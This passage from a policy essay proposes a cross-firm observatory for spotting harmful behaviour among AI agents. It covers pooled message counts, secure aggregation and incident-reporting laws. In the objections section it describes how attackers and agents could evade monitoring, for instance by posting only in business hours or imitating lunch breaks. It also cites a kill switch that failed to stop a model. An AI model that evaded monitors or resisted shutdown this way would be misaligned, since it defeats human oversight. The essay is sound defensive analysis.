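In a federated scheme, each firm analyses its own records and shares only summaries. Suppose 100 firms each count the messages their agents receive each day that contain a request to forward the message. Each firm's count varies randomly around an average of about four, with a standard deviation of two, and the firm attributes these messages to spam. A malicious instruction then starts to spread, adding one such message a day at every firm.

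No firm would notice one extra message, because a firm that averages four such messages a day finds five or more on 37% of ordinary days. The increase is much easier to see in the total across firms. With N firms, the total rises by N and its standard deviation is 2√N, so the increase is √N/2 standard deviations.

| Firms taking part | Usual daily total | Total with the new instruction | Rise in standard deviations |
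|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 100 | 125 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 400 | 500 | 5 |

With 100 firms, chance alone would produce a total of 500 or more less than once in a million days.

The firms don't even have to reveal their own counts. Suppose firms A, B and C have counts of 5, 3 and 7. Each pair privately agrees on a random number: 40 for A and B, 22 for A and C, and 15 for B and C. In each pair, the first firm adds the number to its count and the second subtracts it:

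- A reports 5 + 40 + 22 = 67.
- B reports 3 − 40 + 15 = −22.
- C reports 7 − 22 − 15 = −30.

The reports add up to 15, the true total, because the random numbers cancel. Cryptographers call this secure aggregation. Working versions can still recover the total when a firm fails to report.

The calculation assumes that the firms' ordinary counts vary independently. But if spam rises everywhere on Mondays, the counts move together. A correlation of only 0.05 between firms would raise the standard deviation of the 100-firm total from 20 to about 49, so the same increase would be about two standard deviations. The observatory would have to compare Mondays with Mondays and adjust for holidays and new releases.

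Daily reports are also slow, since a problem that doubles every 30 minutes can double 48 times between them. Hourly reports would be faster, but an extra message a day at each firm would raise an hourly total by only about one standard deviation. Hourly totals are therefore better for fast-growing problems, and daily totals for slow ones.

An alarm would show that something had risen, but not what or where. The observatory could then ask each firm to search its own records and submit the kind of short code that operators can use to count exact copies of a message. Matching codes would show that the same message had reached several firms.

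### What the law requires

Of the laws considered here, only the European Union's AI Act directly requires a company to monitor how its system and other AI systems affect one another in use. Article 72 requires a provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, this monitoring must include an analysis of the "interaction with other AI systems".

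The EU AI Act's monitoring requirement for high-risk systems will cover few agents in the near term. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants probably is high-risk, while one that buys groceries probably isn't. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, each provider has to analyse its own system and has no right to see other companies' records.

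Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A price spiral that costs each buyer a few dollars would probably not qualify, and no single provider would have a faulty system to report.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. The code covers monitoring after release and lists a model's tendency to collude or conflict with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. A developer could therefore examine whether its model tends to collude, but the code creates no shared record of what different companies' models do together.

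OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers cases that cause death or injury, or that involve a risk of catastrophe. GovAI notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the threshold, even though it involved about 700 agents. The law does contain two elements of an observatory, since members of the public can also report incidents and the state must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

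New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, responded to New York's rules by calling for independent incident reporting on open models and agents as well. They cite a worm, demonstrated by University of Toronto researchers, that ran on freely available models and adapted as it moved between devices. The developer of such a model may never learn how people use it, so requiring developers to report incidents wouldn't produce a report.

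US federal policy is less settled. Hoefer reports that in October a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and placed an official in charge of designing a reporting process. On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for what they call control incidents. According to Eurasia Review, these are significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing them. This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack but not agents that cause harm together while following their instructions.

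### Objections and replies

Privacy is the most obvious difficulty, because agents' records show what people buy, ask and worry about. Observatories can reduce it by working mainly with counts and records that leave out message contents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues remove usernames, display names and user IDs from the public posts they collect, and use only language models that don't retain the data for training. The issuer of an identifier could also keep the owner's name private until an investigator shows a good reason to see it. But someone tracing a chain of harmful messages will have to read some of them, so rules should specify who may do so.

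Firms may object that their counts reveal trade secrets, such as how many agents they run or how often those agents fail. Secure aggregation mostly solves this, but it also stops the observatory from checking any firm's figures. The observatory couldn't distinguish a firm that reports zero because it never looked from one that looked carefully and found nothing. Auditors could visit a few randomly chosen firms each year and compare their logs with their reported figures.

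If a government runs the observatory, it could use the records to watch its citizens or hide findings it dislikes. The Associated Press reports that officials in the US assessment body were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which led critics to worry that the government might alter or mute the body's findings. Bollinger and colleagues would keep their proposed body independent of any one country and its security services. It would rely on foundations, but most foundation funding for AI safety comes from the United States and Britain, so they suggest limiting the share that any one funder or region may provide. They also warn that spies would want the data, whoever held it.

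An observatory could also make people feel safer than they are. Suppose only 25 of the 100 firms take part, and the observatory raises an alarm when the daily total reaches 130, three standard deviations above normal. If the malicious instruction were spreading, the total would average 125, and the observatory would raise no alarm on about two days in three. Whenever it reports that it found nothing, it should therefore also publish the smallest problem it could reliably have detected.

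Attackers can adapt to monitoring by avoiding the firms that take part or by sending fewer messages. If all 100 firms take part and the alarm is set at three standard deviations, an attacker would have to stay below about 60 extra messages a day across all of them, which limits the harm. Agents can also change their behavior to avoid detection. Some of the people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed expect future agents to post only during business hours and imitate lunch breaks. The researchers recommend publishing general methods but restricting the detailed signs that investigators look for.

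Agents' messages may become harder to monitor even if nobody is trying to hide anything. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could drift towards compressed formats that people can't read. Software that searches messages for suspicious wording would then fail, although an observatory could still count messages, purchases and price changes.

The hardest objection to answer is that most observatories would be unable to stop the agents they monitor. Even owners sometimes fail to stop their own agents. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automatic kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Stopping agents across companies also poses a legal problem, as Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted a system that many others depend on.

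Firms could agree in advance to pause their agents' messages when the pooled total crosses a threshold. If a harmful instruction has a reproduction number of 3 and agents meet at random, the firms that pause would need to own more than two-thirds of the agents to bring the number below 1. That agreement would be hard to reach on the open internet. In a marketplace, the terms of participation could let the operator pause every member's agents at the threshold, so members would need to agree only once, before an incident.
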